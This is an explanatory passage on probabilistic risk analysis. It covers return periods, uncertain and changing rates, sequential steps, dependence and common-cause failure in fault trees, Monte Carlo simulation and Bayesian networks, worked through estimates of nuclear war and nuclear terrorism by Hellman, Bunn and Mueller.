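In a chain of steps, only the first should be a yearly rate. Hellman's estimate for a Cuban-type missile crisis starts with events that occur at 6% a year and multiplies by ordinary probabilities, so the result is also per year. If an expert gives a later step as a yearly rate, the analyst must convert it to a probability over the time the situation lasts. For example, if the rate of war during a crisis is 60% a year and the crisis lasts one month, the chance of war per crisis is about 5%. A false alarm lasts only minutes, so the analyst needs the probability that leaders decide to launch before someone discovers the error.

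### Return periods

Hellman finds that most people understand a return period, which he calls a time horizon, more easily than a small yearly percentage. His handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* compares five time horizons for full-scale nuclear war. The table below adds the exact probabilities from the formula.

| Return period (years) | Annual rate | Hellman's lifetime risk | Exact, 78-year life | Exact, 100 years | Nuclear plants around your town | Skydives |
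|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Almost 100% | 99.96% | 99.995% | 100,000 | 30 a day |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 54% | 63% | 10,000 | 3 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 1,000 | 2 a week |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.78% | 1.0% | 100 | 1 a month |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.078% | 0.10% | 10 | 1 a year |

Hellman rounds a 78-year life up to 100 years, which makes his entries in the last three rows about 30% too high for a real lifetime. His entry in the 100-year row is too low. He enters 50%, but the correct figure is 54% for a 78-year life and about 63% for a century, which he gives in a footnote in the same handout.

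The comparisons use Hellman's yearly failure rate of one in a million for a nuclear plant and his assumption that one skydive in 100,000 is fatal. An event with a 100-year return period therefore carries the same yearly risk as 10,000 plants or 1,000 jumps a year. The plant figure is a design goal, and if real plants failed ten times as often, 1,000 would match the risk.

The lifetime column also assumes that the war would kill most people. For a less deadly event, a person's chance of dying is much smaller than the chance that the event happens. Hellman gives the example of a nuclear terrorist attack that has a 10% chance of targeting New York and would kill a tenth of the city's people if it did. A New Yorker's risk of death is then a hundredth of the risk of an attack.

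Hellman suspects that the vast majority of people would not accept a return period below 10,000 years for nuclear war. The standard he derived in his post for the Federation of American Scientists is far stricter, at 0.0005% a year. That corresponds to a return period of 200,000 years, or to the risk from five nuclear plants and one skydive every two years.

Even when the return period is long, a war could come soon. If the return period is 100 years and the rate is constant, there is a 10% chance of a war within 10.5 years, a 50% chance within 69 years, and a 37% chance of no war for more than a century. The median wait of 69 years is shorter than the average of 100 because a few very long waits pull up the average.

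In a 2026 interview with Ghose, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year and the "expected lifetime" at about 35 years. An editorial note describes the 35 years as an average, but it is the median, and the average is 50 years. The headline is also too pessimistic for his estimate, since at 2% a year there is a 37% chance of 50 years without a nuclear war. The chance is 14% for 100 years and about 2% for 200.

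### When nobody knows the rate

Hellman's order-of-magnitude estimate runs from about a third of a percent to 3% a year, which he calculates as a 25% to 92% risk over an 85-year life. The lifetime range is fourfold rather than ninefold because no probability can exceed 100%.

The same limit affects the average. Suppose an analyst thinks the rate is constant but is equally unsure whether it is 0.1% or 1.9% a year. The average rate is 1%, and the chance of war in the first year is almost exactly what it would be at a known rate of 1%. Over a century, however, the two possibilities give

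½ × (1 − e^(−0.1)) + ½ × (1 − e^(−1.9)) = ½ × 9.5% + ½ × 85% = 47%

A known rate of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of war within a century. Raising the rate to 1.9% adds only 22 percentage points, because a war was already likely, while lowering it to 0.1% removes 54 points. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore reduces the long-run probability if the average rate stays the same.

When there are more than two possible rates, the analyst calculates the probability for each one and averages the results, giving more weight to the more plausible rates. The lecture notes *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* call this kind of average a "predictive probability". They also separate uncertainty due to chance, which would remain even if the rate were known, from uncertainty about the rate itself.

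Each year without a war is weak evidence for the lower rate, because a peaceful year is slightly more likely if the yearly chance of war is 0.1% than if it is 1.9%. To update the weights, the analyst multiplies each starting weight, here one half, by the chance of the observed number of peaceful years at that rate, then scales the two results to add up to 100%.

| Further years without a war | Chance that the rate is 0.1% | Average rate |
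|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.92% |
| 50 | 71% | 0.62% |
| 100 | 86% | 0.36% |

The average falls because the analyst learns more about the rate. The true rate never changes in this example, so the world has not become safer. The analyst must count each peaceful year only once. If they chose 0.1% and 1.9% after considering the 66 peaceful years since 1955, they can't use those years again to favour the lower rate.

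We can learn little about the yearly probability of nuclear war even from the whole record since 1955. Steward argues in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* (2017) that the evidence cannot distinguish a rate of one nuclear war every 100 years from one every 10,000. Someone who began with even odds on the two rates would, after 66 years without a nuclear war, give the lower rate a probability of about 66%, a modest change given that the rates differ by a factor of 100.

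Steward makes the same point by counting the crises since the Second World War in which nuclear war was a credible danger. He finds three: the Cuban crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War. If each had a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance that all three would end without nuclear war was still 73%. Three such crises in 60 years would make the rate of nuclear war 0.5% a year.

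### When the rate changes

So far the rate has been constant, even when the analyst did not know it. If it varies in a known way, the analyst adds up each rate multiplied by the number of years it lasts:

P = 1 − e^(−(λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …))

Hellman accepts that the risk has varied greatly, but he uses a constant rate for the future because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. That is reasonable for estimating a long-run average, though the risk in nearly every year may be well above or below that average.

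The risk in a particular month can be far above the average. Hellman assigns a tenth of the risk since 1955 to the worst month of 1962, which was only 0.13% of that time. This would make it about 80 times as dangerous as an average month, and Kennedy's odds would make it more dangerous still. An average rate of 1% a year adds up to 0.66 over 66 years. A one-in-three chance of full-scale war in that month would account for 0.41 of this total, leaving an average of only about 0.4% a year for the rest of the period.

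Clustering also affects the chance of war over a decade. Suppose nine decades in ten are calm, with a rate of 0.1% a year, and one in ten is tense, with a rate of 9.1%, so that the average is 1% a year. The chance of war is then 1% over a calm decade and 60% over a tense one, or 6.9% if we don't know which kind is coming. A constant rate of 1% a year would give 9.5%. In this example, finding out whether the world is in a tense period matters far more than refining the average. A record made up mostly of calm years would also provide little evidence of how dangerous the tense ones are.

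The yearly rate may also change permanently. Gross started from earlier estimates of 1% a year for the period after the Cold War and doubled them, citing the loss of arms control treaties, the existence of nine nuclear powers and the prospect of AI making launch decisions. He called the result crude. He may be right that the risk has grown, but his reasons don't show that it doubled rather than rose by half or tenfold.

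According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a Lancet commission on global health threats found records of 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one every three years. The commission also lists the deployment of nuclear weapons by AI as a possible route to war. This route is new, so its rate can't be estimated from the count of past close calls. An analyst has to estimate that rate separately and add it from the date when the route becomes possible.

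Suppose the rate is 0.5% a year now and a new technology will raise it to 2% in ten years. Over the next 30 years, the yearly rates add up to 0.005 × 10 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.45, which gives a 36% probability of war. An analyst who assumed that today's rate would last would get 14%.

A falling rate can change the answer even more. At any constant rate, however small, war eventually becomes almost certain. McNamara's warning that the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons "will destroy nations" depends on this. But if the rate started at 1% and halved every ten years, the yearly risks would add up to only 0.144 over all future time, and the chance of a war ever happening would be 13%. Relying on deterrence for a very long time could therefore be tolerable, but only if governments kept making it safer. Hellman suggests that the highest acceptable yearly risk might also decrease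 over time, since a level acceptable for a decade might be unacceptable for a century.

### Steps that follow one another

Some catastrophes need several developments in sequence, and the analyst has to estimate when the last one will be complete. Forecasting dates for advanced AI often involves such a sequence, and so does forecasting when a country will get its first nuclear weapon. The government must first decide to build one, then its engineers must produce enough enriched uranium, and finally they must build and test a bomb. Suppose the median time for each step is five years from the end of the previous step.

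If the waiting times are independent and exponential, meaning that each step has a constant rate of completion once it begins, the country has about a 34% chance of testing a bomb within 15 years. Adding the medians and treating the sum as the overall median would overstate that chance as 50%.

To see why, first find the rate. A median of five years means that e^(−5λ) = ½, so λ = ln 2/5, or about 0.139 a year. Because each step starts as soon as the last one ends and all three have the same rate, the number completed in t years follows the Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of events that occur at a constant rate. The country has not tested a bomb if it has completed none, one or two of the steps:

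P(all three done by t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + (λt)²/2)

At 15 years, λt is 3 ln 2, or 2.08, and e^(−λt) is 1/8. The chance that no steps have been completed is 12.5%, that exactly one has is 26%, and that exactly two have is 27%. The remaining 34% is the chance that all three have been completed. That chance reaches 50% when λt is about 2.67, which is at 19.3 years.

Medians do not generally add, but averages do. The average time for each step is 1/λ, or 7.2 years, so the average total is 21.6 years. The sum of the medians comes out too early here because a step can take at most five years less than its median but decades more.

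Multiplying the three medians' probabilities also gives the wrong chance that the country finishes within 15 years. The product, ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%, is the chance that every step takes less than five years. It is too low because a quick step can make up for a slow one.

The result depends on whether each step must be finished before the next can start. If all three could start today and run in parallel, the chance of finishing them within 15 years would be 67%, and the median would be about 11 years. A government might design a bomb while its engineers were still enriching uranium. The analyst should therefore ask which steps can overlap before calculating anything.

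Exponential waiting times are a simplification, since they allow steps such as building an enrichment plant to be finished unrealistically fast. If each step instead takes a minimum of two years plus an exponential wait with a median of three years, the chance of finishing within 15 years is still 34%, and the median total falls only to 17.6 years.

The possibility that a step will never happen matters more. If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of ever happening, given the previous ones, the chance that all three happen is only 51%. The chance of a test within 15 years falls to 18%, and the median time to a test rises from 19 years to about 53. An expert who gives a median date for a step may be assuming that it will happen eventually, so the analyst should ask separately how likely it is to happen at all.

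### A dated table

The estimate is easier to check if the analyst writes down the probability that each step will have happened by each of several dates. The example below starts at the beginning of 2027 and uses the original exponential waits, which assume that every step eventually happens. The last column lists evidence that could replace the invented five-year medians.

| Step | Condition | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2041 | Basis |
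|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government orders a bomb | None | 50% | 75% | 88% | Decisions by governments in similar positions |
| 2. Engineers produce enough enriched uranium | Step 1 done | 15% | 40% | 62% | Times taken by earlier enrichment programmes |
| 3. Country tests a bomb | Steps 1 and 2 done | 3% | 16% | 34% | Times from enough material to first test elsewhere |

Each percentage is the chance that the country will have completed that step, and so all the earlier ones, by the date at the top. The percentages can so never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom. The "condition" column records what must happen before the step can begin. If an expert estimates how long step 3 would take once the uranium is ready, the analyst has to combine that estimate with those for the earlier steps before entering a percentage.

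The analyst should recalculate the table as the dates pass. If the government has not ordered a bomb by the end of 2031, the chance of a test by the end of 2041 falls from 34% to 16%. If it has ordered one but the engineers do not yet have enough uranium, the chance rises to 40%. If they have the uranium but have not tested a bomb, it rises to 75%.

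## Combining the steps when they are not independent

The forecast of the bomb programme assumed that the three waiting times were independent, so a government that took years to decide would be no slower than others at enriching uranium. But a government short of money or engineers would probably be slow at every step. How much the assumption of independence matters depends mostly on the type of gate. In some parts of a tree it barely changes the answer, but in others it can make the answer wrong by a factor of thousands.

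### The arithmetic of gates

For an AND gate with two inputs, the formula is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and the analyst can multiply the two separate probabilities. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for counting the cases where both happen twice. With several independent inputs, it is easier to find the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from one:

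P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Engineers call adding small probabilities, as in the power plant example, the *rare-event approximation*. If the inputs are independent with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the sum is 0.03 and the exact answer is 0.0298. For two inputs of 0.1, the sum is about 5% too high. For 0.5 and 0.4, the approximation is useless because it gives 0.9 instead of 0.7. The sum is never too low, so it is a cautious estimate of the probability of failure.

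The table shows how much dependence can matter for two failures that each have a probability of 0.01.

| How the failures are related | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0.02 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| They always happen together | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A mistake about dependence changes the answer by at most a factor of two at the OR gate, but at the AND gate the true probability can be 100 times the product of the input probabilities. Fault trees combine the failures of safeguards at AND gates, so an analyst with limited time should look for dependence there first.

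### Failures with a shared cause

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. NASA's handbook gives real examples. In one, workers installed check valves backwards, and nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards. In another, maintenance workers left several valves in the wrong position. Vibration, moisture or a design flaw can also disable every copy of a part.

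A shared cause that the analyst knows about belongs in the tree, like the single valve that fed both cooling systems in the earlier example. It must have the same name everywhere it appears. NASA warns that if one failure appears under two names below an AND gate, the calculation will treat it as two separate failures and give a probability that is far too low.

The *beta-factor method* covers the shared causes that the analyst cannot list. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable all the safeguards at once. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that two fail together is

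P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 1 in 10,000.

| Number of identical safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
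|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third safeguard cuts the risk by 99% in the independent column but by only 7% in the other. Halving β, perhaps by buying the second safeguard from a different manufacturer, would cut the risk in that column by 45%.

Even a small β, the fraction of failures that are shared, can account for most of the system's failure probability. In NASA's example, three components each fail one time in 1,000, and all three must fail for the system to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of system failure is one in a billion. If 1% of failures are shared, it is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. If only one failure in 1,000 is shared, it is still one in a million.

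Analysts can estimate β for pumps and valves from failure records, as the share of failures that also disabled the other copies. Few such records exist for safeguards against nuclear war, so β is usually a judgement, and the result is nearly proportional to it. NASA recommends trying several values and studying the shared causes more closely if the result changes much.

The method is also crude for larger groups of safeguards, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. A bad batch of parts might affect only two safeguards out of four. More elaborate models give separate probabilities to failures of two, three or four components, but they need more data.

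### Six approvals

Parts can also be dependent because they share a situation, even when they have nothing physical in common. Suppose a government can launch an attack only if six officials approve it, and each would approve in half of all crises. If their decisions are independent, all six approve in 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, of crises.

But the officials are judging the same crisis. Suppose half of all crises are grave, and in those each official approves with probability 0.9. The other half are mild, and in those each approves with probability 0.1. Each official still approves in half of all crises. The chance that all six approve is now

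½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6% + 0.00005% = 27%

That is 17 times the answer we get by assuming independence, although the probability for each official has not changed. The gap depends on how much the gravity of the crisis affects the officials.

| Chance that each official approves (grave crisis / mild crisis) | Second approves, given that the first did | All six approve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
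| 60% / 40% | 52% | 2.5% |
| 70% / 30% | 58% | 5.9% |
| 80% / 20% | 68% | 13% |
| 90% / 10% | 82% | 27% |

In the second row, the first official's approval raises the probability that the second will approve by only two percentage points, which most people would ignore, but over six steps this dependence raises the final probability by more than half.

The chain rule accounts for all this if the analyst uses conditional probabilities. In the last row, the first official approves with probability 50%. An approval makes it likely that the crisis is grave, so the second approves with probability 82%, the third with 89%, and the other three with about 90% each. Multiplying these six figures gives 27%. The National Academies recommend computing a scenario's probability this way because it captures the dependencies among events.

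Dependence can also lower the combined probability. If the second official is more careful after learning that the first has approved, the second might approve with probability 30% after an approval and 70% after a refusal. Each official still approves half the time, but both approve in only 15% of crises, compared with 25% if their decisions were independent.

### Testing whether the figures are conditional

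An expert who answers "50%" for all six officials has probably considered each of them separately. The analyst can make this less likely by writing the condition into the question. NASA does this in its tree for a leak of hydrazine, a rocket fuel. The second event is that the leak is large enough to explode, given that there is a leak, and the third is that the fuel explodes, given a leak of that size. An ordinary AND gate doesn't specify an order for its inputs, so the conditions appear only in the event labels.

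Even with careful wording, some experts will ignore the condition that the earlier steps have happened. The simplest test is to ask for the probability of the same step with and without that condition. If the two answers are equal, the expert should be able to explain why the earlier steps make no difference.

A second test uses the fact that the overall probability of a step is an average over the cases where the earlier step did and did not happen:

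P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

If the first official approves half the time, and the second approves 82% of the time when the first approves and 18% when the first refuses, the second approves in 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 50% of crises overall. An expert who estimates 82% after an approval, 60% after a refusal and 50% overall has made a mistake, because the first two figures imply 71% overall.

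The analyst can also ask the expert directly in how many crises out of 100 all six would approve. If the expert says 20 and the product of the steps is 1.6%, one of the answers is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, but it gives the expert a reason to reconsider both.

Once the figures pass these tests, the analyst should simply multiply them. Adding a beta factor as well would count the same dependence twice.

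### Carrying the uncertainty through

So far each input has been a single number, but analysts usually have only a range, as for most of the steps in the Concorde table. The National Academies point out that a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's only partly reflects this uncertainty, and that analysts need to show separately how unsure they are of the probabilities.

*Monte Carlo simulation* is the standard way to calculate how uncertainty about the inputs affects the estimated probability of the top event. The analyst gives each input a distribution. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates the probability of the top event from those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for that probability, which gives the analyst its median, mean and 95% range. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used such a simulation in their study of nuclear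 war by false alarm.

Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps. The analyst's best estimate of each step's probability is 1%, but 0.1% and 10% are just as likely, and learning the true value for one step would reveal nothing about the others. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely combinations of values.

| Probability of the catastrophe | Combinations out of 27 | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
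| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.5% |
| Lower | 10 | Under 0.1% |

The median is one in a million, the same as multiplying the three best estimates. The mean is 0.037³, or about 51 in a million. The mean is so much higher because the product can be as much as 1,000 times the median but can't be less than zero. Nearly three-quarters of the mean comes from the one combination in which all three steps have a probability of 10%.

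Someone who needs one probability to act on should use the mean, as with an unknown yearly rate, because the median does not reflect how high the probability is for the worst combinations of inputs. But the mean depends on the inputs' highest plausible values, which are often the hardest to judge. If the top value for each step were 30% instead of 10%, the mean would rise 22-fold and the median would stay the same. So it is best to report both, with the range. A dispute over how to combine estimates of AI risk comes from the same choice between averages.

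A simulation can also make a mistake about dependence that is easy to miss. Suppose the three steps are failures of three identical safeguards whose failure rate nobody has measured. The rate is the same for all three, whatever it is, so the computer should draw it once and use it three times. Then only three combinations are possible, and the mean is

(0.001³ + 0.01³ + 0.1³) / 3 = 334 in a million

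That is more than six times the mean from separate draws. The safeguards may fail for separate reasons, but the same gap in the analyst's knowledge affects the estimates for all of them. The inputs to a model of AI risk can be linked in the same way. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection, so if an analyst has underestimated the system at one step of an attack, the estimates for other steps are probably too low.

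Random sampling adds its own error. The mean in the table of 27 combinations would typically be about 12% off with 1,000 draws and about 1% off with 100,000. More draws don't make the input ranges more accurate.

### When the tree may be wrong

All of these simulations use the same tree. If it omits a route to the catastrophe, or has an AND gate where an OR gate belongs, a million draws will give a precise-looking range around the wrong answer.

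This second kind of uncertainty is often larger. Suppose a tree gives a catastrophe one chance in a million a year, and the analyst is 90% sure that the tree is sound. If it isn't, the analyst would guess one in 10,000. The combined probability is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109

This total is 11 times what the tree gives, and over 90% of it comes from the guess. Searching for missing routes might therefore change the total, while refining the numbers inside the tree would hardly affect it.

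One response is to build several trees with different structures. Jackson and colleagues favour this for AI, and compare it to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted best. They add that models can give different estimates of the damage but still rank the remedies in the same order, which may be enough for a decision. If the rankings differ, the analyst can look for the structural assumption responsible.

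The comparison with weather is weaker for catastrophes because forecasters can check their models every day, but nobody can score models of a nuclear war that has not happened. The weights therefore have to come from judgement. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if the same people built them or if they all used the same list of scenarios, because they may all omit the same route to catastrophe.

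### Finding the inputs that matter

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing an input and seeing how much the result moves. In a simple chain of steps, halving the probability of any one step halves the product, so changing each input in turn by the same factor doesn't show which one matters most. The analyst has to move each input across its own plausible range instead.

Varying the rate of tyre failures across its 95% range moves the Concorde estimate of 4.4 crashes per million flights only between 3.3 and 5.7. Varying the chance of fire across its range moves the estimate between about 0.13 and 14. The Boeing 737's rate, at most 1.25, is below the first range but well inside the second. An analyst in early 2000 would therefore have learned very little from counting more burst tyres.

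Changing one input at a time takes the least work of these methods, but it misses combinations. In the table of 27, raising one step to its top value multiplies the median tenfold, while raising all three multiplies it a thousandfold. Trying every combination of low, middle and high values for ten inputs would take 59,049 calculations. A computer can do that easily, but somebody still has to interpret the results. Jackson and colleagues warn that such tests may show a model's conclusions changing greatly across plausible inputs. In that case, reporting a single figure would be far too confident.

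*Importance measures* rank the parts of a fault tree. One common measure is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the part. Another is the factor by which the top event's probability would rise if the part were certain to fail. An analyst needs both, as shown by the water supply with one valve and two pumps, which had a total failure probability of 0.0035.

| Part | Share of the total | Rise if the part is certain to fail |
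|---|---|---|
| Valve | 29% | 286 times |
| Either pump | 71% | 15 times |

The shares add up to more than 100% because both pumps belong to the same cut set. The owner should spend money on better pumps, since they account for most of the present risk. The valve already works well, but it needs the most careful inspection because the plant depends on it completely. The analyst must recalculate the ranking after any improvement. A part left out of the tree gets no ranking, however dangerous it is.

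A more thorough measure, the *Shapley value*, gives each input a share of the result equal to the average amount it adds across every order in which the analyst could introduce the inputs. With ten inputs, this requires results for 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that the model is consistent, but the model could still be wrong.

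### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* represents dependence directly. It links uncertain factors with arrows from causes to effects. Each factor has a table that gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added.

The network for the six officials has seven factors, which are the gravity of the crisis and each official's decision. An arrow runs from the gravity of the crisis to each decision. The analyst has to supply 13 numbers. One is the probability that the crisis is grave, and the other 12 are two probabilities for each official's decision, one if the crisis is grave and one if it is not. A table of every combination of the seven factors would require 127 numbers.

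The network also makes it easy to use new evidence. Before anyone decides, the crisis has a 50% chance of being grave. After one approval the chance is 90%, and after two it is 99%. The network then revises the probabilities for the remaining officials. Jackson and colleagues consider this one of the method's main attractions for AI, because analysts could update an estimate as test results and incident reports arrive.

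However, the tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. No expert could estimate that many carefully, so the analyst has to leave out arrows or assume a simple rule for combining causes.

A standard network also cannot contain loops. If attackers respond to defences and defenders respond to attacks, the arrows form a loop. The analyst can remove it by making a separate copy of each factor for each month, but this multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate. Fault trees have the same limitation. When two systems send signals to each other, NASA cuts the loop by including only the faults that begin inside the system sending the signal. This works for hardware, but in a model of a political crisis it would leave out the back-and-forth that makes the crisis dangerous.

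Whatever the method, the number of possible pairwise dependencies grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. Among n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs have 10 pairs, ten have 45 and twenty have 190. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk assume that the inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. They also warn that modelling the dependencies can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats its purpose, and they see this as a reason to keep models small.

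Before adding any of this detail, an analyst can calculate the probability twice, first assuming the steps are independent and then assuming they are as closely linked as possible. For the six officials, the results are 1.6% and 50%. If the decision would be the same at both figures, the analyst can put off modeling the dependencies. Otherwise, the analyst should look for one or two causes that affect many steps, such as the seriousness of the crisis, before trying to estimate all 15 pairs.

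## How the number of steps changes the answer

Splitting a chain into more steps should not change its overall probability. If an analyst splits a step with a 50% chance into two equally likely parts, each should get about 71%, and if there are four parts, each should get about 84%. But people tend to give every step a middling probability, however small the step, so each extra split lowers the overall estimate.

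| Number of steps | 50% each | 80% each | 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12% |

Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism can vary widely with the number of steps. One published model gives a 29% chance of an attack within a decade, while another calculation gives a single attempt less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

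### Four routes to a bomb

The higher figure comes from *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006), which assumes that two terrorist groups are capable enough to have some chance of success. Each has a 30% chance a year of making a serious attempt to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one, so there are an average of 0.6 attempts a year. In each attempt, the group takes one of four routes.

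| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20%. A group that succeeds then has a 40% chance of producing a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it:

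0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

Each attempt therefore has a 5.6% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion. (The printed equation has 0.5 for supply by a state, but the result fits the 0.05 in Bunn's list of inputs.) With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4%, and the probability over ten years is 29%.

Bunn calls his numbers one plausible set and invites readers to try their own. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous 15 years, which would mean 10% to 20% a year for each of two groups, and he chose 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year figure to between 11% and 21%. He gives no such count for the 40% or the 70%. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making it into a bomb would lower the ten-year figure to 8%.

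Because Bunn shows every step, a reader can also catch his mistakes. In one example, better counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and lowers the others' chance of success by 40%. Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%, but he applied the 40% cut to the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance that each attempt succeeds. The correct figure is about 15%, so the policy would cut the risk roughly in half.

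### Twenty barriers

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the danger is tiny. His *Atomic Obsession* (2010) lists 20 barriers that a group would have to overcome to build a bomb from stolen uranium. The group must find a poorly guarded source, and it must corrupt insiders who then stay loyal. It must smuggle the uranium across borders while the police pursue it, set up a machine shop without making the neighbours curious, and finally set off an untested device before anyone interferes.

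Mueller gives the group a 50% chance at each barrier, which he considers absurdly generous. The chance of passing all 20 is then one in 1,048,576 (2²⁰). At one in three for each barrier, which he finds more realistic, it is one in 3,486,784,401 (3²⁰). Both results depend on his decision to stop at 20 barriers. He notes that he could have split one of them, the handover of the uranium, into three. At 50% each, that would have lowered the chance to about one in 4.2 million, even though the task would be no harder.

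Both of Mueller's figures are for a single attempt by a single group. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) treats the smaller one as a yearly probability, and gives the range of expert estimates as one in three billion to more than one in two a year. The top of that range comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, but Mueller quotes him as saying that an attack on America was more likely than not within a decade, which is about 7% a year. The experts disagree enormously, but by less than the nine orders of magnitude that Downes and Hobbs report.

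### Where the gap comes from

Bunn's 29% is about 300,000 times Mueller's one in a million. Repeated attempts account for a factor of about five of that difference, because the expected number of attempts in Bunn's model is six in ten years. Six attempts against Mueller's barriers would have about one chance in 175,000 of at least one success. Mueller calculates that even 100 attempts would have about one chance in 10,000, and adds that the authorities would learn from each failure.

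The number of routes explains none of the gap. A group in Bunn's model takes only one route at a time, so the attempts are split among the four routes. Mueller's list describes theft with help from insiders, the route with the highest chance of success in Bunn's table. If every group took it, Bunn's chance of success per attempt would rise from 5.6% to 8.4%. Alternatives within Mueller's chain matter more. He concedes that a group could set off the bomb on a ship in port, which would partly merge the last four barriers. Fully merging them into one would make success eight times as likely.

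That leaves a factor of about 59,000 per attempt. The table groups Mueller's barriers under Bunn's three stages and, following Bunn, includes the journey to the workshop in building the bomb.

| Stage | Bunn | Mueller's barriers | Product at 50% each | Chance at each barrier that would match Bunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the material | 20% | 5 | 3.1% | 72% |
| Build a working bomb | 40% | 10 | 0.1% | 91% |
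| Deliver and detonate it | 70% | 5 | 3.1% | 93% |
| Whole attempt | 5.6% | 20 | 0.0001% | 87% |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from building the bomb, which Bunn treats as one step and Mueller as ten. The estimates would agree if a group had an 87% chance of passing a typical barrier instead of 50%. Few people could say confidently whether 50% or 87% is closer to the truth for a barrier like "no locals become suspicious", but the choice changes the answer by a factor of tens of thousands.

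Mueller says he tried to make the barriers independent. He admits they may not be statistically independent, but replies that even a thousandfold correction to his smaller figure would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. The correction could easily be larger. Suppose one group in ten is highly capable and passes each barrier 90% of the time, while the others pass 46% of the time. The average chance at each barrier is still about 50%, but a group picked at random now has a 1.2% chance of passing all 20, more than 12,000 times Mueller's figure for a 50% chance at each barrier. Capability is a shared cause that affects a group's chances at every barrier, just as the gravity of the crisis affects all six officials. A group that has stolen uranium and got it across a border is probably one of the capable ones, so its chances at the remaining barriers should be well above average.

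Mueller's one in a million therefore doesn't follow from his list. The list is still a good reason to doubt Bunn's 40%, since anyone who reads through ten ways for a bomb project to fail may well want to lower it. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb in the 20 years since Bunn published his model, but this doesn't settle the matter, because even at 3.4% a year there was a 50% chance of no such attack in that time.

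Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully put a number on this risk. They point out that Bunn's figures for the black market are based on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any nuclear material. They would use such models only to find out where analysts disagree and what to study next. The comparison above can be used in this way, because it shows that research on how often bomb projects fail would narrow the gap more than research on thefts.

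### Missing branches and divided ones

How an event is divided also affects people's probability estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to imagine 100 times a car fails to start and estimate how many were due to each cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the total share that people with the full tree gave the three missing branches.

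| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14% | 47% |
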